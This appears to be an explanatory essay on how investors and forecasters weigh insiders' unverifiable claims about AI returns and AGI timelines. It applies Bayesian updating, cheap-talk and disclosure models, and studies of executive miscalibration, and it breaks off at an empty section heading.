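# How investors and forecasters weigh insider testimony about AI returns they cannot verify

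## What investors and forecasters are asked to take on trust

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and those that sell them chips and computing power, know things about their business that outsiders cannot look up, such as how many customers are waiting, what it costs to serve them, and how good the unreleased models are. Investors need such facts to value the companies. Forecasters, who publish dates or probabilities for future AI progress, need some of them too. Both therefore rely on insider testimony, meaning whatever people inside a company say, publicly or privately, about its results, technology or prospects.

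Much of that testimony consists of claims that listeners cannot verify when they make a decision, though later events may test them. Most listeners discount such claims, meaning that they adjust their estimates less than they would if they took the claims at face value. (This is separate from discounting future cash flows.) The hard part is choosing how much to discount, because listeners who discount too little are swayed by salesmanship, while those who discount too much can miss something that insiders saw first.

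### Klein's callers and Altman's buyer

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcaster, reported that "person after person" from AI labs and government had been telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. By AGI he meant a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. In the notes to his podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein described them as lab employees, researchers who follow the labs' work and former White House officials. One of them, Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, became his guest.

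The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein had offered little reason for his view beyond what insiders told him and one good experience with an AI research tool. Marcus wrote that the industry has a "vested interest in making people believe that AGI is imminent", because its valuations depend on that belief, and that it has fooled many officials who lack technical training. Klein had anticipated part of this objection. He stressed that the labs were not paying Buchanan, his interviewee, a remark that Belshaw singled out in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*. That answers the charge of bias only if Buchanan formed his view independently of people whom the labs do pay. He may have done so to some extent, since he talked in the interview of drawing "the lines on the graph", and anyone can check a published trend.

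How far a statement should shift a listener's belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks AGI by 2028 has a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If lab employees are three times as likely to phone a columnist when AGI is close than when it is not, each independent call triples the odds, and the first raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If they would be equally likely to phone either way, the ratio is 1 and the call should change nothing. Hearing from "person after person" is also weaker evidence when the callers learned their views from one another, since ten such callers are closer to one witness than to ten.

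Marcus's point about motive pushes the ratio towards 1 but doesn't show that the claim is false, and Marcus did not rest his case on it. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero" because, in his view, AI systems still lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as generalising reliably beyond their training data. He also cited a reference class (a set of similar past cases used to predict a new one) of earlier technology promises, such as driverless cars. And he quoted insiders himself when they spoke against their own interest, for instance Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, conceding that AI had so far done little for economic growth. Marcus also has a stake in the question, because he has long advocated a rival approach to AI. The period that Klein's callers named had not ended by December 2026.

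Lab employees may believe everything they say and still be miscalibrated, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't match how often they turn out to be right.

The other exchange took place around the start of November 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared with Nadella on a podcast hosted by Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI. Gerstner asked how a company with $13 billion of revenue could plan to spend $1.4 trillion. "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," Altman replied, according to Axios' *Why the AI executives are mad at their investors*. He also said the revenue figure was too low. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) later cited a Financial Times report that revenue for all of 2025 was $13 billion, though Altman may have meant run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue, often one month's, over a full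 year.

The offer to find Gerstner a buyer is some evidence that the plan can work, since people who want the shares at that price presumably think it can. But most of them have heard the same testimony as Gerstner, so their willingness to buy adds little to the evidence he already had.

In the BG2 episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, Nadella said he had not seen a single OpenAI business plan that the company had failed to beat. His testimony was valuable because he had seen plans that the audience had not. He was also speaking for one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Altman told him on air that he hoped Microsoft would make a trillion dollars on the stake.

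### Three things people mean by "AI returns"

Arguments about whether AI "pays" often go wrong because people are talking about different companies' money. A chip maker's sales can be strong while an AI developer's profit margin, or the gain to a business that uses AI, is poor. Jim Covello, who runs global equity research at Goldman Sachs, thinks the returns were split in this way in mid-2026. In an interview reported in Lichtenberg's *At some point you’ve got to make money* (2026), he said that chip companies were thriving at the expense of everyone above them in the chain, and that the gains to business users remained the unanswered question.

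Suppliers' sales are the easiest to see, because Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon are publicly traded and report results every quarter. These reports show that customers are buying, but not that they will earn the money back or keep buying. When an executive says that demand exceeds supply, outsiders cannot see the orders behind the claim.

Developers' margins are harder to verify. The number that matters most is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. While a developer is private, only its managers, directors, auditors and some of its investors can see that number, and everyone else relies on what they choose to disclose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its finances public in 2026 when it published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public.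 *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the updated prospectus showed $17 billion of quarterly revenue and a return to operating losses. OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft by the middle of the year.

Gains to businesses that use AI are the least visible. Only the user company can observe them, and it may not measure them well. An AI developer's executive who describes customers' savings is giving second-hand testimony, however sincere. The surveys are weak evidence too. Lichtenberg cites MIT research in which 95% of organisations reported no return on AI pilots, but some pilots may have been too new to show one. He also cites an EY survey in which 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks, which leaves out any gains. George Lee, Covello's more optimistic colleague, argues that the productivity gains are real and show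 up mainly in companies built around AI from the start. In July 2026 the Bank of England still saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", as quoted in Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*.

### Claims about money and claims about capability

All three of those quantities are financial, but Klein's callers were making a capability claim, about what AI systems can do or soon will. Anyone with an account can try a released model, only employees and chosen testers can try an unreleased one, and nobody can try one that does not exist yet. Financial claims also vary in how well they can be checked. An auditor can confirm last quarter's revenue, but revenue in 2030 is a guess, though an insider can base that guess on better information.

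Most of the financial claims nevertheless depend on claims about capability. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumed gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. It estimated from data on computing use that the margin was already about 44%, but said that no disclosure could confirm the revenue figure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, so revenue would have to grow to between five and seven times that level to meet the valuation's assumptions. Whether that growth is plausible depends largely on how capable the models become, which is what Klein's callers were talking about.

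### How the testimony travels

The most formal channel is the quarterly earnings call, on which a listed company's executives present results and take questions from analysts. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, took from the October 2026 round that demand for AI was strong and spending on it was enormous. Companies also use these calls and investor briefings to publish forecasts of their own earnings or sales, known as management forecasts or guidance. Calls also include many looser claims, some of them AI washing, which means exaggerating or misrepresenting a company's use of or investment in AI.

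Share prices show how investors react. Meta's shares fell 14% after its autumn 2025 results, when it reported record revenue and hinted at higher spending. To separate such a reaction from market-wide price changes, researchers calculate the abnormal return, which is the share's gain or loss beyond what the market's movement would predict.

Private companies rely more on presentations to selected investors, and the figures in them can change quickly. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and its July presentation gave $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Neither figure is obviously comparable with the $1.4 trillion that Gerstner had asked about a few months earlier. In private meetings, executives can also say things that never appear on a slide, leaving investors no record to check them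 against later.

Some of this information comes out through leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one person familiar with what OpenAI had told its investors. Readers have to trust the company, the leaker and the reporter, and the leaker chose which figure to pass on. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), a less flattering leak from around the start of December, relies on several people who knew the company's finances.

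Insiders also make claims in informal conversations with journalists, forecasters and officials. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes Buchanan as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen that transformative AI was likely before 2030. Nobody audits these conversations, and a columnist who repeats a claim from one gives it a much larger audience.

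### From belief to money and back

Such talk affects what it describes. Investors who believe that far stronger systems are close will buy shares and bonds at prices that make sense only if they are right. The company spends the proceeds on computing power, which lets it train larger models and serve more customers. The models improve, revenue rises, and the original claim looks more plausible. Altman described the link between computing power and revenue on Gerstner's podcast, saying that with ten times the computing power OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue, but it would have a lot more. Governments can also contribute to this process. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that Washington, under both Biden and Trump, has used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead in a race to AGI.

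This makes the testimony hard to evaluate. If a prediction comes true partly because people believed it and funded it, its success is weaker evidence that the insider had special knowledge. Failure is also ambiguous, because a sound plan can collapse when lenders lose patience. Covello grants that AI optimism is partly responsible for the bull market that keeps investors patient. But investment alone cannot make the predictions come true, because the businesses buying AI eventually have to make or save money with it. Lee expects total spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and thinks only new economic activity, beyond the profits AI takes from existing firms, could repay it.

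Within one week in November 2026, reports on OpenAI's fundraising pointed in opposite directions. On 2 November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the company was falling short of its goals. Four days later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it had found new money. The Information's December figures put OpenAI's cash burn at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and a company spending at that rate has to keep persuading people to fund it. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) put OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030 and reported that the company had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

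### How much money is riding on it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that third-quarter capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta totaled more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' combined forecast for all of 2026 was $720 billion to $740 billion, up from roughly $640 billion in January.

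Promises of future spending are larger. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment, power or buildings not yet delivered, which stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) relays a Bloomberg count from 31 October that puts the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year before. The total is rough because it includes some television-style content rights and consumer gadgets, the companies define their commitments differently, and Microsoft's numbers date from June.

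Borrowing pays for a growing share of AI investment. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with strong credit ratings. The Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027. It put the potential exposure of six such companies at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, guarantees and purchase promises. Faisal (2026) notes in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure is not a loss. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its policy committee called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and attributed part of the recent swings in asset prices to uncertainty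 about how much AI investment will turn into earnings.

Economists distinguish cheap talk, which costs nothing and cannot be checked, from a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false. A binding contract to buy computing power looks like a costly signal of confidence in future demand, but the signal is weaker if the buyer can cancel. Anthropic's prospectus gives the terms of its commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that these total $895.4 billion, from a company that had just moved from a $974 million quarterly operating profit to a loss. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than four times the latest quarter's revenue, so Anthropic's managers have staked a great deal on further growth. But AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes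 that some $213.8 billion of the total, nearly a quarter, carries termination rights or depends on conditions before it starts, so Anthropic might never have to spend that part.

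## What economic theory says about claims that cannot be checked

A listener who cannot check a claim can still estimate how often people in the speaker's position would make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance that an AI developer's returns are strong at 30%. She thinks insiders say "returns are strong" 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, since they have shares to sell and staff to recruit. Among 1,000 such companies with one insider speaking at each, insiders would make the claim at 285 of the 300 with strong returns and at 490 of the 700 with weak returns. The claim is true at 285 of these 775 companies, so the forecaster should raise her estimate from 30% to about 37%.

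Bayes' rule, the odds calculation applied earlier to Klein's callers, gives the same result in one step. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.58. Her estimate should change much more if an insider admits that returns are weak. Insiders at only 15 of the strong companies, but 210 of the weak ones, would admit this, so her estimate should drop to about 7%. This is why Nadella's remark that AI had done little for economic growth deserves more weight than a boast from him.

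People with different initial estimates of AI returns can still agree on a claim's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely insiders are to make it when returns are strong than when they are weak. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that one piece of news is more favourable than another for every listener, whatever they believed beforehand, exactly when its likelihood ratios are higher. So a sceptic and an enthusiast can debate how often insiders would say "strong" when returns are weak, without debating their initial estimates.

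### Ten insiders, one source

Ten independent statements would multiply the odds by 1.36 ten times, a factor of about 21, and raise the forecaster's estimate to about 90%. Statements are independent if, among companies whose returns are equally strong, hearing one insider's statement makes the next insider's no more or less likely. If ten people repeat what they heard at one staff meeting, their statements count as one, and the estimate should stay near 37%.

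Usually the forecaster does not know whether the insiders are independent or share one source. If she thinks the two are equally likely before hearing the testimony, her estimate after all ten say "strong" should be about 48%. Ten independent insiders would all say "strong" only about 20% of the time, whereas ten people with one source would do so about 78% of the time, so unanimity is evidence of a shared source. The midpoint between the estimates for the two cases, about 63%, is too high because it ignores that evidence.

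Insiders who have never compared notes can also share a motive. Suppose the 70% figure is an average. At half the companies with weak returns, staff keep to a company line and say "strong" 95% of the time, and at the other half they say it only 45% of the time. One statement raises the estimate as much as before, but ten now raise it to only 46%, because the forecaster can't tell a company with strong returns from one with weak returns whose staff keep to the company line. Interviewing more insiders barely helps. The forecaster needs a witness with a different motive, such as a customer who has just renewed or cancelled a contract.

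### Why the highest claims are the vaguest

The 95% and 70% were guesses. Explaining where such numbers come from requires working out what the speaker gains from each possible message. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) does this for a speaker who knows the truth, cares what the listener does, and can say anything without penalty. Its model is the standard account of cheap talk, and the simplest version needs only school algebra.

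Suppose the strength of a company's returns is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the number and sends the listener a message. The listener then estimates the number and loses the square of the estimate's error. The speaker wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a bias of 0.05, and loses the square of the estimate's distance from that target.

Exact, honest reports cannot last under these conditions. If the listener believed every number, a speaker whose true figure was 0.50 would report 0.55. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the speaker would then have reason to add another 0.05. Vaguer reports can last, where the speaker says only which of a few ranges contains the true figure and the listener responds with the midpoint of that range.

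The speaker whose figure falls exactly on a boundary determines how long the ranges must be. She must be indifferent between the message for the range below and the message for the range above, or speakers just to one side of her would switch. Call the boundary t, the length of the lower range L and the length of the upper range U. The two messages lead to estimates at the midpoints of their ranges, t − L/2 and t + U/2, and the point halfway between these is t + (U − L)/4. She is indifferent only if that point equals the estimate she would like, t + 0.05, which gives U = L + 0.2. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the bias.

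With three ranges, the lengths are L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. They have to add up to 1, so L = 2/15. Four ranges would need lengths that add up to 4L + 1.2, which exceeds 1 for any positive L, so three is the most the speaker can sustain. The boundaries fall at 2/15 and 7/15:

| Message | Where the truth lies | Length of range | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 2/15 | 1/15 (0.07) |
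| "Fair" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 1/3 | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "Strong" | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 (0.73) |

A formula in *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the same boundaries. The upper one is easy to check by hand, since a speaker at 0.467 would like an estimate of 0.517, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73.

"Strong" covers more than half the scale, so an executive whose returns are slightly below average, at 0.48, uses the same word as one whose returns are spectacular. A finer vocabulary would fail at the top. Suppose listeners recognised an "exceptional" category from 0.9 to 1 and an "excellent" one from 0.8 to 0.9, and estimated returns at the midpoints, 0.95 and 0.85. An executive at 0.89 wants an estimate of 0.94, so she would claim to be exceptional, as would others just below 0.9. A top message would deter her only if it were broad enough to put the estimate well above the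 one she wants. The pressure to exaggerate is weaker at the bottom, because a speaker biased upwards has no reason to pretend that things are worse than they are.

Cheap talk still reduces this listener's average squared error by about 81%, from 0.083 with no message to 0.016 with the three messages. But her typical error is four times as large after hearing "strong" as after hearing "weak".

The vagueness hurts the speaker too, since her average loss is the listener's plus the square of the bias. *On the Price of Transparency* shows that she would commit in advance to reporting the exact figure if she could, which in this example would reduce her average loss from 0.018 to 0.0025. Even a biased company therefore has a reason to welcome an auditor before it knows what the auditor will find.

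The theory has held up in later work. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof.

### How biased is an AI executive?

The number of ranges a speaker can credibly distinguish depends on the speaker's bias. In *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), three ranges are possible only when the bias is below 1/12, and two only when it is below 1/4. Above 1/4, the speaker can convey nothing. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, that some speakers want the same response whatever the truth is. In the simplest such case, where the listener either acts or doesn't, no message from the speaker is informative. A founder who wants the highest possible valuation in every circumstance looks like such a speaker.

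Most executives probably have something to lose by misleading investors, so the model can still apply to them. *Truth and Deception* (2026) describes a speaker who gains one unit for every unit by which the price rises but incurs a penalty for leaving listeners with a belief she does not hold herself. The penalty is e/2 times the square of the gap between the price and her own expectation, so she would choose a price equal to her expectation plus 1/e. On the scale from 0 to 1, an e of 20 gives the bias of 0.05 used above, while an e of 4 or less makes her testimony worthless. It is therefore useful to ask how much an executive would lose by deceiving investors, whether through lawsuits, lost colleagues or a bad conscience. Unlike Sobel and Crawford's speaker, an AI executive talking about 2030 does not know the truth. If she is sincere, she incurs no penalty however wrong she is, because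 the penalty depends on the gap between the price and her own expectation.

The audience also matters. When an executive talks to investors on a podcast, customers, recruits and regulators are listening too. In a three-person example in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, a witness raises the speaker's effective bias from d to d + d². This changes little for most values of d, but a bias of 0.08 would rise to 0.086, just above the 1/12 threshold, which would cut the number of ranges from three to two.

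Experiments suggest that biased speakers reveal more than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as speakers and logged 39,569 messages. At a bias of 0.12, a speaker in the theory can convey only which of two ranges the truth falls in. Seven of the language models, pooled, conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as that limit (the eighth too often broke the required format). They mostly reported the truth plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. The paper also cites laboratory studies in which human speakers often reveal more than the theory predicts. This is weak evidence about founders, because neither language models nor laboratory volunteers have a fortune in shares at stake. It does suggest that ordinary honesty makes claims more informative than the model predicts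 from incentives alone. But listeners can correct for a bias only if they know its size, and no outsider knows the size of an AI executive's bias.

Comparisons are more trustworthy than overall verdicts. In an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, included in Wolitzky's slides, a seller has two goods and is paid the same whichever one the buyer takes. Her claim that both are excellent is uninformative, but she has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer learns only which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, an AI executive who says that business customers are more profitable than consumers may be telling listeners more than one who says that the whole company is thriving. She could still be comparing two poor businesses, and the argument fails if she cares even slightly which one investors admire.

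### When silence is informative

The analysis so far assumed that the speaker could say anything. It changes for facts that someone can check afterwards and that the law punishes people for misstating, such as last quarter's gross margin. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples as an example. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six. Since buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the number.

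Economists call this unravelling, and Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. In the example, students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather disclose. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to disclose. This continues until everyone has disclosed.

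Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but not falsify them. He also showed that if the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that each fact left out is no better than the worst one shown. By the same reasoning, if a developer has dozens of comparable measures and shows investors five in a slide presentation, the others are probably weaker than all five.

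Grossman limited this argument to statements that can be verified. A doctor can disclose where he trained, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague for anyone to verify. Similarly, an AI company's audited revenue can be verified, but a promise that its next model will transform the economy cannot. An executive's silence about such a promise should cause no alarm, because a company with no basis for the promise could have made it too.

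### Two good reasons to say nothing

Unravelling requires disclosure to be free. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost, such as helping a competitor. According to Zhu's (2015) summary in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the manager then discloses only news good enough to clear a threshold. In Smith's version, if a company's value is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs it 10, companies worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors value a silent company at 10, the average of that group. If the cost is 30, companies worth up to 60 stay silent. At a cost of 50 or more, no company discloses, so investors learn nothing from silence.

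Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold news that competitors could not use. One explanation, which Smith works through, is that some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass as uninformed. Even a small share of uninformed managers lets a fair number of others do this. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose one manager in ten has no information. By Smith's equation, informed managers with values below about 24 keep quiet, and investors value every silent company at about 24. If half the managers are uninformed, both the cutoff and the valuation rise to about 41.

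Which economic model fits AI companies depends on the fact in question. Managers know last quarter's revenue and roughly what it costs them to serve customers, so the model with uninformed managers fits those facts poorly. Smith doubts that it applies to earnings guidance either, because a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. The model fits research better. Smith's example is a drug trial whose result arrives at an unpredictable time, and a training run is similar. When a lab says nothing about its next AI model, that model may be disappointing or unfinished.

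AI developers have a better excuse for silence about their current finances if disclosure would hurt their business. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. A training method that works clearly qualifies because it is valuable to every competitor, so a lab that refuses to describe one should lose little credibility. Gross margin is a less clear case, though competitors could use it to judge how far the developer can cut prices, and large customers could use it to bargain.

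The harm a firm suffers from disclosure depends partly on competition. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) starts from the premise that rivals may use what a firm tells its investors. According to Smith's slides, the effect of announcing good news depends on whether the news is also good for rivals. A technical lead that others cannot copy discourages them, so the firm gains with investors and against competitors by announcing it. If the news is strong demand for a product that several firms sell, announcing it attracts competitors and weakens the firm's competitive position.

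This would imply that firms lose something when their executives say demand exceeds supply. But Smith also describes a model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which a possible entrant decides whether to join the market. If everyone is already optimistic, the entrant will probably join anyway, and the firm loses little by revealing good news. That looks like AI in late 2026, with the largest cloud companies already planning to spend more than $700 billion in the year. AI companies therefore lose little by boasting about demand, which makes secrecy about it harder to excuse.

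*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, each informed party reveals less if others reveal more, and a listener can end up worse off with additional informants. Leaks and outside estimates of an AI company's margin might therefore reduce what the company volunteers. When hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, each informed party reveals more if others do.

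Verrecchia (2001) surveyed disclosure theory in *Essays on Disclosure* and found "no central paradigm", only stylised models that each explain a small piece. These models are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for any threshold computed from them.

### Paying to be believed

In 1977, Hayne Leland and David Pyle gave the classic financial example of a costly signal, an owner who sells part of a business and keeps the rest. An owner who would rather spread her risk gives up some of that chance by keeping a large stake, so investors can infer her confidence in the business from how much she keeps.

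A simplified example shows why investors can infer a business's quality from the share its owner keeps. A business is worth either 100 or 60, and only its owner knows which. Keeping half of it concentrates her wealth so much that she would pay 20 to be rid of the risk. Investors assume that any owner who keeps half has the good business. The owner of the good business gets 50 from buyers and holds a half worth 50, which leaves her with 80 after subtracting 20 for the risk. If she sold all of it, buyers would take it for the poor one and pay only 60, so she does better by keeping half. If the owner of the poor business also kept half, she would get 50 from buyers, but her half would be worth only 30, which would leave her with 60 after the risk. She can get the same 60 by selling the whole business for its true value, so she gains nothing by keeping half. In Leland and Pyle's full model, quality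 varies continuously, and the share an owner keeps rises with it.

Insiders' holdings in AI companies are a weaker signal than this. An employee who cannot sell without the company's permission is not choosing to hold. A founder may keep shares for the votes. Someone who has already sold enough to be rich bears less risk on the remaining shares, so keeping them is weaker evidence of confidence. A large sale is also ambiguous, since sensible people diversify. Even a stake that is freely chosen and risky for its owner shows only that the owner believes in the company. Altman's offer to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares was not a signal of this kind, because it did not change Altman's own exposure.

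Spending can also make a claim more credible. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* studies speakers who can destroy some of their own wealth as well as talk. As the amount they can burn shrinks towards zero, the outcomes that pass the paper's plausibility test converge on the most informative version of cheap talk. This suggests that even a small sacrifice can help. But the money must be the speaker's own. Managers who sign a large computing contract are mostly risking shareholders' and lenders' capital, and a manager with stock options might welcome the gamble. The contract is better evidence when the managers would lose their jobs or their own savings if demand fell short.

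Grossman suggested warranties as another method for cases where quality is hard to describe but failure is easy to see. A car buyer cannot assess the engineering but can tell when the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead of making claims about quality. In his model, buyers who are offered less than a full warranty conclude that the seller is hiding something. An AI company could similarly charge only for work that its system completes to the customer's satisfaction. If it insists on payment up front, the customer bears the risk of unsatisfactory work and may reasonably wonder why the company won't take that risk itself.

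### Speakers who need to be believed again

Concern for their reputation can keep people honest even when nobody can check their claims at the time. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) builds on a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future sales. The same reasoning applies to claims. Suppose an executive could gain 10 by exaggerating today, and being believed is worth 2 to her in every later quarter. If she values each quarter's gains at 90% of the previous quarter's, her future credibility is worth 18, which is more than 10, so she tells the truth. If there is only an even chance that anyone will ever discover the exaggeration, the expected loss is 9, so she exaggerates. Her reputation also won't stop her if she is about to sell everything for a gain of 100.

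Grossman modeled a seller who will never deal with the buyer again, because that seller has the strongest reason to mislead. He found that even this seller cannot fool rational buyers about facts they can check later. He set aside claims that buyers cannot check later. Reputation is most needed for those claims but is least effective there, since listeners can hold a claim against the speaker only if events eventually test it.

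Managers of listed companies behave as though reputation matters. Smith cites research finding that they publish bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, and suggests that some want to be known for candour. Fear of lawsuits is another explanation, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

Among AI companies, the discipline should be strongest for cloud companies, whose executives face the same analysts every quarter. Private developers that raise money repeatedly have some of the same incentive, especially if they must return to the same investors. The temptation to exaggerate is greatest at an initial public offering, since early holders may then cash out, though the company still has to report afterwards. The discipline is much weaker for claims about distant dates. An executive who predicts revenue for 2030 may have left or sold by then, and listeners may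 have forgotten who made the prediction. Klein's callers, except for Buchanan, faced even less pressure because his listeners did not learn who they were. Klein can remember which callers turned out to be wrong and stop taking their calls, but his audience has to trust him to do it.

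## How accurate executives are about their own companies

A reputation for honesty protects investors from an executive's lies but not from her mistakes. The models in the previous section mostly assume that the speaker knows the truth but may not share it. An executive who talks about next year's sales, however, is forecasting, and her forecast can be too high because she is sincerely too optimistic or because she deliberately overstates what she believes. Investors on an earnings call would hear the same words either way, but the remedies differ. Anonymity, for example, should reduce deliberate overstatement but does not correct sincere optimism.

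To tell whether executives are honestly mistaken or misleading investors, researchers need evidence of their beliefs beyond their public statements. That evidence can come from anonymous surveys or from executives' choices about their own savings. The clearest evidence comes from Japan, where companies give the government confidential versions of forecasts that they also publish. When researchers can't observe beliefs, they can test whether forecast errors change with the reward for misleading investors and the chance that investors will notice.

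### Finance chiefs who were too sure

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, report on a quarterly Duke University survey that ran from June 2001 to March 2011. Most respondents were chief financial officers of mid-sized and large US companies. They forecast the return on the S&P 500 index of US shares over the coming year. They also gave a low figure and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the first and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the second. If respondents had judged their own uncertainty correctly, the return would have landed between the two figures 80% of the time. Over more than 13,300 forecasts, it did so only about 36% of the time.

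The finance chiefs surveyed had little reason to misstate their views on the whole stock market and did not have to give their names, so their answers probably reflected what they believed. The return came in below their range 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time, so excess optimism was not the main problem. Their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.5 percentage points, when a range covering 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 would have been 42.2 points wide. They widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough. In quarters of above-median expected volatility, only 23% of returns fell inside the ranges, compared with 59% in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006.

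Only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted for the survey usually replied, and ten years contain only about ten separate one-year outcomes, however many people forecast each one. After allowing for that overlap, the researchers put the standard error at 7.8 percentage points, so a gap of 44 points is very unlikely to be chance. They also checked whether respondents were just bad with numbers by asking how many years a dollar that doubles annually takes to reach a million. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who did badly gave ranges no narrower than the others did. In Japan, Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki repeated many of the tests on chief executives and found that 36.3% of returns fell inside the executives' ranges.

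Executives know more about their own companies than about the stock market, so they might be better calibrated about their companies. In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues asked 331 of them for the same three figures about the return on their companies' investments that year. Their answers implied a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 36.5 for returns on capital at listed US companies. That benchmark is crude because nobody collected the projects' actual returns. Stronger evidence is that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects, which suggests a personal habit rather than better information about the projects.

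This suggests how to correct a sincere forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 36% of outcomes must be made about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80%. Suppose an AI executive is 80% confident that next year's revenue will be between $80 billion and $100 billion. If she is as overconfident about revenue as the finance chiefs were about shares, a listener should widen that range to between $63 billion and $117 billion. The midpoint stays at $90 billion, so the correction adds uncertainty without lowering expected revenue.

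### Chief executives who bet on themselves

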